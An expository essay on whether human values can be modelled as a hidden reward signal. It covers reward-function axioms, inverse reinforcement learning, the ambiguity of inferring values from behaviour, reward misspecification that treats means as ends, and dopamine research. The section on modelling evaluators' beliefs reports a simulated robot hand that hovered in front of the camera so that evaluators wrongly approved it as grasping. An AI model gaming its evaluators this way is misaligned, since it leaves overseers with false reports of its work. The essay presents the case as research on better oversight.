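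Continuity also fails for anyone who gives one value absolute priority over another. A parent may say that no amount of money would justify any risk to a child's life. The same parent accepts a small risk by driving the child to the cinema, which suggests that the priority isn't absolute in practice. But people who take such risks may still regard the priority as the correct standard. We could represent such a priority with several numbers compared in order, looking at the second only when the first is tied.

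*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several Markov rewards together can characterize any set of deterministic policies. For example, one tape could count Ben's presents and another Cora's, and Alice could require each count to be at least one. But tasks that need more than one reward violate at least one of the five axioms.

Alice's fairness violates the fifth axiom. Before she has given any presents, she is indifferent between giving one to Ben and giving one to Cora. Multiplying a preference of zero strength by any factor still gives zero, so under the axiom she should remain indifferent after giving Ben a present, but she prefers to give the next one to Cora. Gratitude, promises and a taste for variety also make later preferences depend on earlier events in this way.

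A desire for stability has the same effect. Suppose a worker's income in the first month is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and she can choose either amount for the second month. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of her first month's income always gives a total of 1. If she ranks these options by the average total minus more than twice the variance, she prefers the steady total, so her second choice depends on the first month.

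A weaker condition than the fifth axiom requires only that an identical first step never reverse a preference between what follows. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that this condition leads to a reward for each step and a factor that multiplies later rewards. The factor can exceed 1, so later rewards may count for more than earlier ones. The condition doesn't help Alice, since a present to Ben creates a preference where she had none.

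Bowling and colleagues respond to the evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing a goal from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. This is a good reply when people want to correct their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann report that some participants changed their minds when Slovic and Tversky argued for one answer to Allais's problem. But the reply is less convincing for the judge and the nurse, because a reflective person need not find all careers comparable. Violations of the fifth axiom need not be errors, and we can often remove them by adding memory to the state, such as a record of who received the first present.

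### Paying for the change in guaranteed utility

If the reward may depend on the whole history, the fifth axiom is unnecessary. Bowling and colleagues point out that for finite histories, we can define the reward for each step as the resulting change in utility. For endless histories, we can combine this idea with the worst continuation that Wyeth and Hutter use. Let the guaranteed utility $g(h_t)$ be the lowest utility that any continuation of the history after $t$ steps could have. The reward on the tape at step $t$ is then
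$$r_t = g(h_t) - g(h_{t-1}).$$
When we add up the rewards, the intermediate values of $g$ cancel:
$$r_1 + r_2 + \ldots + r_n = g(h_n) - g(h_0).$$
If the utility is continuous in Wyeth and Hutter's sense, $g(h_n)$ approaches the utility of the whole history as $n$ grows. The undiscounted total is therefore that utility minus $g(h_0)$, which is the same for every history and cannot affect any choice.

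Suppose Alice now gives presents for three years. Her utility is 10 if each child has received at least one present and 4 otherwise, so she starts with a guaranteed utility of 4.

| Presents | Guaranteed utility after each year | Payments | Total | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, Cora, Ben | 4, 10, 10 | 0, 6, 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Ben, Ben, Cora | 4, 4, 10 | 0, 0, 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Ben, Cora, Cora | 4, 10, 10 | 0, 6, 0 | 6 | 10 |
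| Ben, Ben, Ben | 4, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 4 |

The total reward is always 4 less than the utility. Giving Cora a present in the third year earns a reward of 6 if she has had none and 0 if she has already had one, so the reward must depend on the past. The reward is never negative, because each step can only rule out possible continuations, which can't lower the utility of the worst one left.

The same method works when the utility depends on hidden facts. If $g$ is the lowest utility that the world's history so far still allows, the tape can give rewards for events that Alice never perceives. With a discount factor of 0.9, we would have to enlarge later rewards to cancel the discount. A change of 0.1 at step 50 would need a reward of about 17.5, and later rewards could grow without limit. *Utility versus Reward function*, an essay on how far the two are equivalent, notes that some bounded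 utilities have only an unbounded reward function and others have none.

Some utilities can't be expressed by any reward, however much of the history the reward takes into account. One example is the utility that gives 1 to an endless life in which a person keeps visiting an old friend forever, and 0 to a life in which the visits eventually stop. This utility isn't continuous. Suppose some stream of rewards added up to it. The person could visit every day until the running total rose above 2/3, which must happen because a life of endless visits totals 1. She could then stop until the total fell below 1/3, and repeat this cycle forever. Her visits would never end, so the total would have to approach 1, but it would keep moving up and down instead.

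### When every behaviour has a reward

Human lives are finite, so such exceptions matter less than the opposite problem, which is that a hidden reward can fit any behaviour. Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* shows that any policy is optimal for some reward that depends on the history as well as the state. We can construct one by giving a reward of 1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes after that history, and 0 otherwise. A man who puts his keys in the fridge every Tuesday earns the maximum under a reward built this way, and so does a stone that rolls downhill. We therefore learn very little about people from the fact that some reward fits their behaviour.

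If the reward can depend only on the current state, the claim that a suitable reward exists could turn out to be false. In Alice's two-year problem, there are 15 possible sets of acceptable plans, and such a reward can make exactly the plans in the set optimal for 9 of them. But this number depends on how we describe the state. If the state includes a record of everything she has done, all 15 sets have a suitable reward again. The claim could therefore be false only because of the same restriction that prevented a reward from expressing Alice's fairness.

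Kosoy's instrumental rewards avoid arbitrary descriptions of the state because they depend only on how the environment would respond to future actions. If the location of the keys on Tuesday left no trace, the reward can't depend on it. We must still exclude a constant reward, which makes every policy optimal. In a world with detailed records, much of the past remains part of the state, so the restriction excludes fewer rewards.

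A better test is to fit the tape to some choices and use it to predict others. *The syntax and semantics of goals* describes experiments in which researchers move the water in a maze a rat has learned. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, they take this as evidence that it had a goal and not just a habit. Similarly, a tape that rewards the stranger's survival and one that rewards writing cheques fit Alice's past gifts equally well, but the first implies that she will change charities if she learns that thieves take the nets, while the second implies that she won't.

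Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable Markov reward in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them, so requiring the same reward to work across environments is a real restriction. We might also prefer tapes with short descriptions. "Ten for a living stranger" is much shorter than a list of rewards for every cheque Alice has ever written. But this preference for simplicity fails as a guide to her values when we don't know how rationally she pursues them.

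### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, so it needs an assumption about how rewards lead to actions. The simplest is that the person always chooses the best action. A common alternative is noisy rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. A noisily rational person choosing between two options picks the better one about 73% of the time if it is worth 1 unit more. If Alice chooses one charity over another in 73 cases out of 100, we can conclude that it is worth about 1 unit more to her.

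Some uncertainty about the reward is harmless. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves a rational person's choices unchanged, so it doesn't matter which version we infer. Other uncertainty disappears with more varied observations. If a café sells only tea and coffee, we can't learn from a customer's orders how much she likes cocoa, but we can offer her cocoa as well and see whether she chooses it.

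Mistakes are harder to handle because people make them systematically. If mistakes were random, as noisy rationality assumes, someone who returned to a slot machine fifty nights in a row would have to value gambling very highly, because random errors would not all favor gambling. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore treat the person's method of choosing as a second unknown, which they call a planner. A planner is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. A planner and a reward are compatible with a person if together they produce the person's policy. Every reward is compatible with every policy, because for any policy there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward is.

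Consider the compulsive gambler from earlier, who stays at the machine instead of going home. At least four explanations fit:

| Reward for staying | Reward for going home | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Rational: takes the higher reward |
| −1 | 0 | Anti-rational: takes the lower reward |
| 0 | 0 | Indifferent: stays whatever the rewards are |
| 0 | 1 | Rational, except that it stays when a machine is in sight |

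Most people would find the last explanation plausible if they had heard the gambler's regrets the next morning. Armstrong and Mindermann call the other three degenerate, because anyone could construct them from his behaviour alone without understanding him. But the explanations imply different ways to help him. If the rational one is right, a friend should lend him money to continue. If the anti-rational one or the last one is right, she should take him home. If the indifferent one is right, nothing she does matters.

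More observations don't help, because the degenerate explanations can fit any amount of behaviour. One of them assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the gambler does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, yet the ambiguity remains.

Caution only partly protects against not knowing the true rewards. Suppose the friend must choose for the gambler between two options, and his true rewards are 1 for one and −1 for the other. Picking the wrong option reduces his reward by 2 compared with the right one, while tossing a coin reduces it by 1 on average, whichever option is right. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general result of this kind. For any policy followed by a helper who doesn't know the true rewards, some reward function makes the loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

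### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. Their argument has four steps:

1. Given any compatible pair, a short additional program can apply the planner to the reward and produce the policy. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
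2. Given the policy, another short program can construct each of the three degenerate pairs. So these pairs are hardly more complex than the policy, and are among the simplest that fit.
3. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back gives the same policy. So every pair has a counterpart with the opposite reward and nearly the same complexity.
4. A pair that people would find reasonable contains much more information than the policy, so it is considerably more complex than the degenerate pairs.

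Suppose the policy takes a million bits to describe, a degenerate pair takes 100 bits more than the policy, and the reasonable pair takes 10,000 bits more than the policy. A prior that halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit then makes the degenerate pair $2^{9900}$ times as probable as the reasonable pair.

The first three steps hold in any programming language that can express the basic operations briefly. Without that condition they fail, because somebody could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the reasonable pair. The fourth step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence about human judgement. For example, people let irrelevant numbers influence what they will pay, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair must specify how much of each price reflects desire and how much reflects error. Judgements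 about this vary between cultures and individuals, and even within one person when the order of questions changes. If the policy determined the answer, we would expect more agreement.

The problem may be less deep than it seems. The shortest program for the gambler's behaviour may well calculate that behaviour from something like his actual desires and biases. A degenerate pair would then contain that calculation, but attach the name "reward" to its output rather than to any of its parts. The theorem shows that simplicity won't lead us to the right part, but that part may still exist.

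People do infer each other's preferences, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, about plausible rewards or reasonable planning, that cannot be learned from observation alone. For example, we might assume that a person's calm regret about an action is evidence that it was a mistake. The gambler's remarks the next morning would then support the last explanation in the table. Without such an assumption, the remarks are just more behaviour that the indifferent planner can also produce.

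### Telling ends from means

Inferring a hidden reward from people's choices can fail badly even if they plan perfectly, because their choices depend on what they expect to happen later. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a person chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

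The paper's main example has three states, which we can illustrate with a mountaineer. Each day she waits for a permit, she has a 1% chance of getting it. Waiting has a reward of 0. When the permit comes, she spends a day packing, which she dislikes (a reward of −1), and then a day on the summit, which she loves (a reward of 100). After that she waits again. A full cycle lasts 102 days on average and has a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per day.

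Suppose a machine plans for her but mistakenly gives each day of packing a reward of 5. The full cycle now seems to earn about 1.03 per day, while packing forever seems to earn 5. The machine therefore keeps her packing forever, and she actually gets −1 per day, the worst possible result. The mistake was small compared with the value of what packing leads to, since a day that begins with packing is worth about 97 more to her than one that begins with waiting, once we count the summit ahead.

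Marklund and colleagues show that a common method of learning rewards makes this mistake. The method asks people to compare short stretches of behaviour and assumes that they judge only the rewards within each stretch. But the mountaineer also considers what comes next, so she strongly prefers a step that leads to packing. Given enough comparisons of single steps across all the states, the method learns the future value of each state and treats it as the reward. The learned reward is 0 for waiting, about 97 for packing and about 99 for the summit. Packing forever then seems to earn about 97 per day, and the full cycle less than 2 per day.

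With longer stretches, the method learns a mixture of reward and future value. In the three-state example, even a slight mixture produces the worst result if the summit is valuable enough and permits are rare enough. In general, the danger arises when people can achieve an end only rarely but can stay at a means for as long as they like. Marklund and colleagues prove their results about severe failure only for their example, and they expect their definition of a mixture to be too strict for real settings.

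A reward for progress can avoid this failure. The rewards based on guaranteed utility also credit steps that lead to something better, but they credit each improvement only once, so Alice can't earn another 6 by giving Cora the same kind of present again.

### Inferring values from mistaken beliefs

With a hidden reward, an observer must also separate what people value from what they believe. Alice's gift has an expected survival reward of 8 if she values a life at 10 and believes the nets will work with probability 0.8. It has the same expected reward if she values a life at 20 and believes the probability is 0.4. We can't infer which is true from her gift alone, even if we know she is perfectly rational.

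Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling human evaluators' beliefs directly. They describe an earlier experiment in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was learning to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only hovered between the ball and the camera, and the evaluators approved because they believed it had grasped the ball. A learner that doesn't account for this belief will infer from the approval that hovering is good, while one that has a model of the belief can infer that grasping is good.

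In this model, an evaluator's score for a video is the sum of her rewards for certain features, each weighted by how strongly she believes the feature is present. If we know her beliefs and scores, we can solve for the rewards, provided her beliefs vary enough between videos. Suppose the features are that the hand grasps the ball and that the ball stays undamaged. If she is sure both are present in every video and scores each one 10, we know only that the two rewards add up to 10. If she then gives 7 to another video, in which she is sure the hand grasped the ball but damaged it, grasping is worth 7 and avoiding damage is worth 3.

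We can then apply these rewards to what really happened, including events she did not see. Lang and Forré prove that the remaining ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs across all the videos vary enough to cover the combinations of features that can occur. In the sealed-room example, with such a model, we would attribute the doctor's high score for a green light to her belief that the patient had recovered.

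The method requires knowing a lot in advance, including which features the evaluator cares about and what she believes after each observation. Lang and Forré therefore also study models flexible enough to include the true one, and they tentatively propose building them from the internal representations of large AI models. Even a perfect model of beliefs wouldn't remove Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity. Lang and Forré assume that the evaluator's score correctly reflects her rewards, given her beliefs, which is an assumption about her planner.

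### What brain measurements would add

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns behaviour, and two brains can produce the same behaviour in different ways. Recordings of brain signals, discussed in the next section, could therefore rule out explanations that behaviour alone cannot. Suppose the gambler's brain produces a signal that rises when he looks at the machine, and he goes home when researchers suppress it. This counts against the indifferent planner as an account of the mechanism, because such a planner would keep him at the machine whatever happened to the signal.

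Experiments on the brain could also help separate means from ends. If a signal rises when the mountaineer starts packing, researchers could tell her that the summit has closed permanently. A signal that tracked her enjoyment of packing should stay the same, while one that tracked the summit ahead should fall. This would show how her brain evaluates packing, but not whether she would endorse that evaluation.

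The sign of the reward remains ambiguous even with a complete recording. We can describe the gambler's brain as choosing the action with the strongest signal and call that signal a reward. We can also negate every measurement, call the result a reward, and say that his brain chooses the action with the lowest reward. Both descriptions fit the same neurons and experiments. We naturally prefer the description in which people seek what is good for them, but that is a normative assumption, and it may be wrong for the gambler.

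A truly hidden tape is outside the brain. Brain recordings might show that Alice thinks about a living stranger when she gives, which would help us work out what she believes the tape rewards. But to write the tape, we would still have to decide which facts in the world match her thought. Recordings of the gambler might likewise show one signal behind his evening craving and another behind his morning regret. However precise the recordings were, we would again need a normative assumption to choose the signal that represents his values.

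## Reinforcement signals in the brain

The brain could contain something close to a hidden tape, such as a stream of numbers that trains a person who cannot inspect it, although the brain signals that strengthen behaviour are not truly hidden. Steven Byrnes's account of how people come to desire things starts from such training signals. Neuroscientists have looked for them mainly in the neurons that release dopamine, a chemical that neurons use to influence each other.

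Several different quantities are called reward. Suppose a monkey gets fruit juice one second after a light comes on. The juice is a primary reward because the monkey finds it rewarding without having to learn what it leads to. The light acquires a learned value as the monkey comes to expect juice after it. If the juice doesn't arrive, there is a reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward the monkey gets or newly expects and the reward it had predicted. Only primary reward corresponds to the numbers on a reward tape. Learned value is a forecast of those numbers, and the prediction error is a correction to the forecast.

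### How prediction errors drive learning

The simplest rule for learning from errors updates a prediction $V$ each time a reward $r$ arrives:
$$V_{\text{new}} = V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$
The term in brackets is the prediction error. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, controls how far each error moves the prediction. Suppose the monkey predicts 0.5, receives 1 and expects nothing further. The error is 0.5, so a learning rate of 0.1 raises the prediction to 0.55. The next reward of 1 produces an error of 0.45 and raises the prediction to 0.595. After 22 such rewards, the error is below 0.05 and further rewards barely change the prediction.

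This rule explains an effect called blocking. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes an example in which a rat learns that a light predicts food. Experimenters then present the light together with a sound, again followed by food, but the rat learns nothing about the sound. The light already predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from.

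The rule does not account for timing, although an event may predict a reward that comes much later. Temporal difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s, compares successive predictions instead of waiting for the final result. The value $V_t$ is now the predicted total of all rewards from step $t$ onwards, with later rewards discounted. If the predictions are right, $V_t$ should on average equal the reward at step $t$ plus $\gamma$ times the value at the next step, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The error is the difference between the two:
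$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$
When no further reward is expected, $V_{t+1}$ is 0 and the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, as before. But the error can also be positive at a step with no reward, if the animal discovers that one is coming.

Suppose the juice is worth 1, there is no discounting, and the monkey cannot tell when the light will come on. The formula gives these errors:

| Situation | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
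|---|---|---|
| Untrained monkey, juice arrives | 0 | 1 |
| Trained monkey, juice arrives | 1 | 0 |
| Trained monkey, no juice | 1 | −1 |

### Recordings from dopamine neurons

Schultz and colleagues compared the formula with recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. The neurons were in two parts of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra, which send fibres to regions involved in motivation and the choice of actions. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light appeared, and then received a drop of juice. The recordings matched the table:

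- Before training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived.
- After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice.
- When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell below its normal rate at the moment the juice would have come.

The neurons' firing dropped more than a second after the light, with no other event in between, so the monkey's brain must have tracked when to expect the juice. If fully predicted juice came half a second early or late, the neurons responded to it again. They fired in the same way for juice and for a piece of apple, but not for a puff of air on the hand or salty water in the mouth. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons responded in these ways.

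On this account, dopamine carries the prediction error rather than the reward itself. The same drop of juice produces a burst in an untrained monkey and no response in a trained one. We therefore can't measure an animal's total reward by adding up its dopamine signals. If nothing more is expected after step $n$ and the predictions don't change along the way, the undiscounted errors add up to
$$\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \ldots + \delta_n = (r_1 + r_2 + \ldots + r_n) - V_1.$$
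The intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the total reward minus what the animal expected at the start. A monkey that expects 10 drops of juice and gets 10 has a total error of 0, while one that expects 1 drop and gets 3 has a total error of 2.

The term $r_t$ is the closest thing in this model to a reward tape. Schultz and colleagues assume that information about reward reaches the dopamine neurons as a separate input and combines there with the change in the prediction. Their model needs this input but does not explain why juice counts as 1 and salty water does not.

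The input seems to reflect what a reward is worth to the animal, not just its physical size. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* describes recordings from 83 dopamine neurons as monkeys received juice from gambles. Each gamble gave one of two amounts with equal probability: 0.1 or 0.4 millilitres in the first, 0.5 or 0.8 in the second, and 0.9 or 1.2 in the third. A win always brought 0.15 millilitres more than the gamble's average, but the neurons' responses varied with how much the extra juice was worth to the monkey at that level.

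*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes the resemblance between dopamine signals and prediction errors as one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. The resemblance is often easier to see in groups of neurons than in single ones. In the control rats studied in *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* (2024), 13 of 44 dopamine neurons responded significantly to unexpected rewards and 7 to the absence of expected ones. Negative errors are harder to measure because, as *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* points out, a neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero.

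Experiments that change the signal can show that it causes learning, which recordings can't. Dudhabhate and Costa highlight one in which Steinberg and colleagues overcame blocking in rats by using light to activate dopamine neurons. In the example with the light and the sound, an artificial burst when the food arrives supplies the missing error, so the rat learns about the sound. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes a likely mechanism in the striatum, a region that helps to select actions. Dopamine released after an unexpected reward strengthens connections that were active just before it, which makes the animal more likely to repeat what it had just done.

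### Evidence that dopamine signals something else

An animal could also learn by looking back when a reward arrives and checking its memory for events that come before rewards more often than chance. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argue that animals do this, and that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. They devised eleven tests for which this theory and temporal difference learning make different predictions. They measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens core of mice, part of the lower striatum, because the evidence for prediction errors was strongest there.

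In the simplest test, mice that had never taken part in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random moments, every 12 seconds on average. As the mice got used to the sugar, the dopamine response grew in every mouse. A prediction error should have shrunk slightly, because the sugar was most surprising at the start. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, which suggests that they did not have to learn that sugar was good.

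Two other tests used cues. In one, mice learned that sugar came 3 seconds after the start of a sound, and the experimenters then lengthened the delay to 9 seconds. Discounting should have reduced the value of the sound, but the dopamine response to it hardly changed, even though the mice soon adjusted the timing of their licking. In the other test, one cue predicted a second cue, which predicted sugar. The experimenters suppressed dopamine from the start of the second cue until the sugar arrived. Temporal difference learning predicts that this would prevent learning, but every mouse learned the task.

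Jeong and colleagues conclude that dopamine in this region does not signal reward prediction errors. They concede that some untested version of temporal difference learning might fit their data, because the theory leaves researchers free to decide how an animal divides its experience into states. Their own theory also uses prediction errors, but these concern how often events occur.

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports that the amount mice learned from each pairing of a cue and a reward was proportional to the time between rewards. Suppose one mouse gets a reward every 30 seconds and another gets one every 5 minutes. After an hour they have had 120 and 12 pairings, but each of the 12 teaches ten times as much, so both mice have learned the same amount. With a fixed learning rate, the mouse with more pairings should have learned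 more. The paper explains the result with a model in which animals learn by looking back.

Qian and colleagues, by contrast, took their results as a sign that animals predict forwards. They gave extra rewards to weaken the link between a cue and a reward, and the link weakened more when no other cue came before the extra rewards. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* argues in response that animals may treat different cues for the same reward as similar, in which case a reward that follows one cue also helps to preserve the link with the other.

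Some dopamine signals don't seem to concern reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go to a left or right port depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly low or mostly high. In the lower part of the striatum, dopamine behaved like a reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum, further back, it rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the one being recorded, and it hardly responded to rewards.

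This movement signal shrank as the mice learned the task. It grew again when the researchers replaced one familiar sound with white noise, which made the mice's own movements harder to predict. Greenstreet and colleagues call it an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly it predicted that action. If a mouse goes left after predicting left with strength 0.9, the error is 0.1. If the white noise lowers the prediction to 0.5, the error rises to 0.5.

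Stimulating dopamine in the tail of the striatum as the mice made their choices led them to repeat those choices when they heard similar sounds. But the mice neither sought out nor avoided a place where they received the stimulation, so it seems to have strengthened their habits without being pleasant or unpleasant. A computer model that learned only from action prediction errors never mastered the task, because it kept repeating its random early choices. The model learned faster from action and reward prediction errors together than from reward prediction errors alone.

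Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that their mice repeat what they first did to get rewards, and that the habit preserves the results of that earlier learning. This is more plausible than saying that the mice value repetition for its own sake, as we would have to if we counted every signal that strengthens behaviour as a reward. A person may likewise have a strong habit without wanting its result.

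Dopamine also seems to help animals learn facts that have no value to them yet. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine in rats learning to predict neutral cues as well as rewards, and found that the signal followed errors in both kinds of prediction. In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) presented a cue after a reward instead of before it. The animals still learned to associate the two unless the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons at the transition from reward to cue.

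Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to improve the temporal difference account significantly or to abandon it. The alternatives they list include causal learning, errors about things other than value, and the idea that dopamine signals how noticeable an event is. *The phantastic organ* (2026) presents another, in which dopamine represents confidence in one's current plan. Since an unexpected reward usually raises that confidence, the signal would often look like a reward prediction error. None of these theories treats dopamine as a record of primary reward, so even after settling the dispute, we would still need to find what corresponds to the tape.

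### Where primary reward comes from

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) explains how Singh, Lewis and Barto trace primary reward to evolution. They imagine an agent that computes its own rewards from its observations and learns to maximize them. Natural selection favours agents with high fitness, which depends on how many descendants they and their relatives leave. Animals can't observe how their actions affect their lifetime fitness, so they can't learn from fitness directly. The best reward function is the one that leads to the highest average fitness:
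$$r^* = \arg\max_r \; \mathbb{E}\,[F(h)]$$
Here $h$ is the history of an agent that learns from the reward function $r$, $F(h)$ is its fitness, and the average covers all the environments it might live in.

Suppose sweet plants are nourishing in nine valleys out of ten and poisonous in the tenth. Animals that find sweetness rewarding leave 3 offspring each in the nine valleys and none in the tenth, for an average of 2.7. Animals indifferent to sweetness leave 2 each in every valley. Evolution should therefore favour the reward for sweetness, although in the tenth valley it kills every animal that has it.

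Fitness resembles a hidden reward tape more than anything inside the brain does, because the animal never observes it and nothing in the animal learns from it. But this doesn't make it a good measure of human values. Alice's gift to an unrelated stranger probably does nothing for her fitness, and she would not think less of the gift if she learned this.

In a theory published in 2014, Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin tied reward to the body's needs. The body has a preferred level, or set point, for quantities such as water, sugar and temperature. The animal's drive measures how far its body is from these set points, and its reward is how much an action reduces the drive:
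$$D(H_t) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^n\Big)^{1/m}, \qquad r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$
Here $H_t$ is the state of the body at step $t$, $h_{i,t}$ is the level of the $i$th quantity, and $h_i^*$ is its set point. The constants $n$ and $m$ determine how quickly the drive grows as the body moves away from its set points.

For example, if $n = 2$, $m = 1$ and water is the only variable, an animal that is 3 units short has a drive of 9. Drinking 1 unit reduces this to 4, so the drink has a reward of 5. If the animal is only 1 unit short, the same drink has a reward of 1. If it needs no water, the drink takes it past its set point and has a reward of −1.

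Keramati and Gutkin show that an animal doesn't gain by making itself thirsty so that it can enjoy a drink. If $\gamma$ is less than 1 and the drive stays within limits, the discounted rewards add up to
$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \ldots = D(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\,[D(H_1) + \gamma D(H_2) + \ldots].$$
The animal can't change its starting drive, so it maximizes its reward by keeping its later drive as low as possible, which in this model is the same as keeping its body stable.

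Because food and drink take time to affect the body, the animal in their model estimates the effect from the taste. Primary reward is then a kind of guess about what the body needs, and it can be wrong. An artificial sweetener, for example, can be rewarding even though it provides no energy.

Bodily needs can also change the appeal of a reward before the animal has any new experience of it. Rats normally dislike very salty tastes, but Sotala cites an experiment in which rats deprived of salt began to want it before they had tasted it in that condition. The simple update rule can't explain this, because it changes a prediction only after an outcome. Dudhabhate and Costa similarly report that the dopamine response to a particular reward drops as soon as that reward loses its value to the animal.

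### Goals that make outcomes rewarding

People also find things rewarding that meet no bodily need, such as finishing a crossword. In 2019, Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield proposed extending set points to goals of this kind, so that reward depends on getting closer to a goal. Suppose Alice wants to save £1,000 and has £400. A gift of £100 reduces the distance to her goal from £600 to £500, which is rewarding. Once she has £1,000, another £100 brings her no closer to this goal, although she may set a higher one. The theory explains why the gift is rewarding given her target, but not why she chose that target.

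In 2022, Samuel McDougle, Anne Collins and colleagues tested whether an arbitrary goal can turn a meaningless outcome into a reward. Participants learned by trial and error which choices were likely to succeed. In some trials, success earned them points. In others, it produced a new abstract image that the experimenters had just told them to treat as the goal. People learned from these images even though the images had no value outside the experiment. In brain regions connected with dopamine, scans showed activity similar to the response to rewards. The scans also suggested that the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and in keeping instructions in mind, influenced this activity. However, such scans measure changes in blood flow and oxygen, so they do not directly show that dopamine was released.

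Goals may also explain why the value of an outcome depends on its alternatives. Getting $1 feels better when the other possibility was nothing than when it was $10. In 2023, Gaia Molinaro and Anne Collins modelled this by combining the external reward with an internal reward for reaching one's goal. Suppose the value of an outcome is the average of these two rewards, the external reward for $1 is 0.1, and the internal reward for reaching the goal is 1. If the goal is to get the larger amount, $1 is worth 0.55 when the alternative is nothing and 0.05 when it is $10.

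Molinaro and Collins compared their model with the theory that people rescale each outcome to fit the range of possible outcomes. Across seven studies, their model explained people's choices at least as well. But the range theory also explains much of this behaviour, so the choices alone don't prove that the brain generates an internal reward for reaching a goal. The brain scans make this more plausible, because the outcome in that case had no value apart from the goal.

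### Self-stimulation, wanting and liking

Experimenters can bypass both bodily needs and goals by stimulating the brain directly. In Olds and Milner's experiment, rats pressed a lever to send a small electric current through electrodes in their brains. One rat with an electrode in the septal area, near the front of the brain, pressed the lever more than 7,500 times in 12 hours. When the experimenters switched off the current, the rat almost stopped pressing.

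These results show that stimulation can reinforce behaviour, but the electrodes affected many kinds of neurons at once. Schultz and colleagues note that pathways associated with dopamine are among the most effective sites for self-stimulation. More precise experiments suggest that the timing of stimulation matters. The neuroscientist Weixing Pan reports that stimulating dopamine neurons at the time of a reward can be enough to make animals start and keep seeking the reward, but stimulating them in place of a cue is not.

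The update rule suggests why direct stimulation might be so powerful. A natural reward of 1 can't raise a prediction above 1, because the error shrinks to zero as the prediction approaches 1. But suppose every lever press produced an artificial error of 0.5, whatever the rat expected. With a learning rate of 0.1, the predicted value would rise by 0.05 each time and reach 375 after 7,500 presses. Dudhabhate and Costa mention a theory that explains addiction by unbounded errors of this kind, though they note extensive debate about whether it is true.

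The rat's behaviour doesn't show that it enjoyed the current. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish wanting, the pull a reward exerts on behaviour, from liking, the pleasure it gives. In a 1998 study, they used a toxin to destroy up to 99% of the dopamine in parts of rats' brains. Such rats make no effort to eat and will starve unless someone feeds them. But when the experimenters put sugar water in their mouths, the rats made the same tongue movements as healthy rats, and they still gaped at bitter quinine.

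Tongue movements are only indirect evidence of pleasure, but they suggest that the rats still had liking without wanting. The rats also came to dislike a sweet taste after it was paired with illness, so their reactions could still change with experience. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine is responsible for wanting but is not needed for pleasure or for learning what is pleasant. This conflicts with the view of dopamine as a general teaching signal, though dopamine could still be necessary for other kinds of learning, such as learning which actions to repeat.

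A compulsive gambler may badly want another hour at the machine but get little pleasure from it. A reward tape fitted to his wanting would give that hour a high number, while one fitted to his liking would give it a low number. Sotala offers the preliminary conjecture that the values that matter most to us involve liking, because wanting without liking seems closer to an undesired compulsion.

### How closely the brain resembles a reward tape

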